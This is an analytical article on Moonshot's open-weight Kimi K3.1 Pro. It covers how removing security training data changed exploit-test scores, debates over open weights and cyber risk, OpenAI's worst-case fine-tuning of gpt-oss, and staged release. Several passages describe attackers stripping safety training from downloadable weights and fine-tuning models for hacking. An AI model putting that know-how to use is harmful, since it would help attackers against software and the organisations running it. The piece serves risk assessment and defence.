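Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as the company trained it further on top of Kimi K3. According to Maier, the company traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but somebody must have included the security tasks, perhaps with defence in mind.

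For the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that data, using an internal test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. In each task, the model gets a program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model supplies while the program's usual protections are on.

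The version without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0 per cent. Constantin adds Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. The last column of the table is calculated as explained below.

| Model | Tasks solved | Solved if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
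| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Comparing two versions of one model is a good way to measure what a safeguard does, though few developers publish such comparisons. Moonshot's two versions differ mainly in the security data, so the gap between their scores is an estimate of what removing that data achieved. Comparing the new model only with Kimi K3 would have shown the score rising from 33.3 to 81.0 per cent, without separating the effect of removing the data from the effect of all the other training.

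The estimate may be very imprecise, though. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks, although a multiple such as 42 would also fit. With 21 tasks, the effect would be a difference of two tasks. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large in Moonshot's favour would occur by chance about a third of the time. The jump from Kimi K3 is far too large to be explained by chance.

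At face value, the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). This may slightly understate the removal's effect, because the stronger version scored close to the top of the scale, where there is little room for differences to show. The released model failed on 19 per cent of tasks, twice the stronger version's 9.5 per cent.

### Why the removal did so little

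The timing of the data removal is probably part of the reason. Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro started from a model that had already learned a good deal about security. Moonshot removed data only from later stages, while the encouraging results in biology come from filtering before pretraining. Those results are not good evidence that Moonshot's data removal would be hard to undo.

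The model may have learned much of the rest from the general coding data that Moonshot kept. A model trained by reinforcement learning on long programming tasks also learns to test ideas, read error messages and recover from mistakes, all of which help with exploits. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed hacking tasks mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as using time poorly and giving up on promising approaches. If such weaknesses limit a model, fixing them through ordinary coding training will make it a better attacker, even without more security tasks.

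Filters also miss some relevant data, because a crash report or a code fix can describe a security flaw without mentioning security. Moonshot hasn't said how much data it removed, so we can't tell how much of the small effect came from an incomplete filter and how much from skills that carry over from general coding.

Outsiders can't check the figures either, because Moonshot hasn't published the test. It also hasn't reported what happens when someone fine-tunes the released model further. The version with the material left in gives a rough idea of how well a modified copy could do. A determined attacker might get past that level, or might struggle to find equally good data.

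The released model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's later range tests. Faisal reports that these tests did not cover exploit development, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the removal. AISI also did not test the version without the removal, so it's unknown whether Moonshot's changes lowered the range scores.

### A limit that moves with the frontier

Moonshot explains its decision by saying that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's range results fit that claim, because Mythos 5 came out four and a half months earlier.

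The removal also changed K3.1 Pro's rank among open-weight models on Moonshot's own exploit test. It scored below V4.1-Flash but would have scored above it without the removal. If the test had 21 tasks, the margin is one task in each case.

The principle's weakness is that it sets no upper limit. Moonshot could publish a model with any skill, however dangerous, once a closed model had it. The two Astra models, now among the strongest closed models, beat AISI's hardest range, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Under its principle, Moonshot could release an equally capable model in 2027. The principle also treats a closed model with filters and account bans as equivalent to a downloadable model without them, although most attackers can freely use only the downloadable one.

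Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if each developer asks only whether its model is much riskier than existing ones, open-weight models can become dangerous through a series of small steps, without any single release looking like a mistake. They recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Moonshot also argues that open weights help organisations inspect their own software, and that these abilities should spread gradually. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, makes a broader case for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before release. He also thinks skilled attackers gain less, because they can already get into almost any organisation by traditional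 means.

These advantages are real, but most of them apply equally to closed models. Saxe wants developers to offer strong cyber abilities widely in closed models, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. He expects attackers to avoid services that monitor them, and he concedes that open weights can be more useful to attackers, who can remove the safety training and add skills. He wants more American open-weight models mainly because he fears that companies in democratic countries will otherwise come to depend on models the Chinese government indirectly controls. He considers this a greater danger than attackers getting better tools.

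Open-weight models have a distinct value for defenders who can't use closed ones. A hospital may not be allowed to send its code to another company, and a small software project may be left out when a developer gives a new model only to selected partners. The benefit depends on how many such defenders there are and whether they would use an open-weight model, and nobody has measured either.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely keeps his view that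 open models provide balance between attack and defence, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

His caution seems right, because a quiet month is weak evidence about a model that people can keep using for years. The October disclosures aren't conclusive evidence of harm either, because somebody can now fix the disclosed flaws, and Lambert does not show that open-weight models found most of them.

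### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can't take back published weights, so it makes sense to test beforehand what a hostile user could turn the model into. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues criticised the usual practice of reporting how often the released version refuses harmful requests, because a determined attacker won't use that version.

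OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then modified gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and kept the modified versions private.

The modification changed hacking performance very little. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below those of OpenAI's closed model o3. On five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused a hacking test. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code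 on their own machine, but so many failures on a live network would be hard to hide.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in cyber, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI uses "High" for a level of capability that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm. The finding contributed to the company's decision to release the models.

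The study had gaps, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product. It compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on biology, but only with o3 on hacking, so the study doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than models attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues also used fairly simple harnesses and little training material, and they acknowledged that others might get better performance from the model.

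The conclusion about cyber risk is out of date, since open-weight models have now completed much harder networks than the ones gpt-oss failed. But worst-case testing matters more than it did then, because a modest improvement could make a model that already succeeds in some attempts considerably more dangerous. There was a wider margin for error when the model failed every range. No comparable worst-case study of Kimi K3.1 Pro has appeared.

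### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model as a service before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. The delay also gives governments time to test the model.

Kimi K3 shows that this can work, at least up to a point. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due to be released. They found that the model was well behind the leading closed models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights came out as promised, with a restrictive licence. A licence can influence what companies do with a model but is unlikely to deter criminals.

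Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and AISI published its range results for the model on 8 December. By then anyone could have downloaded the model, so this public warning could help defenders but came too late to affect the release.

Testers can run a few ranges in a week or two, but that probably leaves the developer too little time to do much about a bad result. If testers found a dangerous skill, the developer might have to remove data and repeat months of training. Testers would also need to test modified copies, which requires access to the weights, and neither institute can force a Chinese company to provide them or to wait. Early testing is therefore most useful when the developer has said in advance what result would make it delay or cancel the release. Moonshot's principle moves toward such a commitment, but it leaves the measurement to Moonshot.

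Governments could also set limits. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws, AsiaOne reported. The draft was still open for comment. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could restrict Moonshot more than its own principle does.

### Using the months that remain

Whatever developers decide, defenders can prepare before open-weight models catch up. AISI calls this a short window and cites the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and use AI to strengthen defences.

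AISI's range tests give this advice some support. Kimi K3.1 Pro usually failed against baseline protections and always failed on Zero Energy, which has stronger ones. But AISI didn't run the same network with and without protections. It also expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the Astra models, which beat Zero Energy.

The window is short compared with the time the work takes. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, about as long as the lag, and no business had to keep running on it in the meantime. Most organisations will have to start with the weaknesses that attackers use most. Saxe lists exposed administration pages, logins that need only a password, software with known flaws, accounts with too many permissions, undivided networks and broken logs. Fixing these doesn't require predicting which model will attack, and it also helps against human attackers.

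New flaws are harder to prepare for, because finding them early helps only if people can repair them fast enough. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the October disclosures strained the teams who respond to security emergencies. If repairs are already the bottleneck, finding flaws faster won't make defenders much safer, and a few extra months of lag may help less than having more people to do the repairs.
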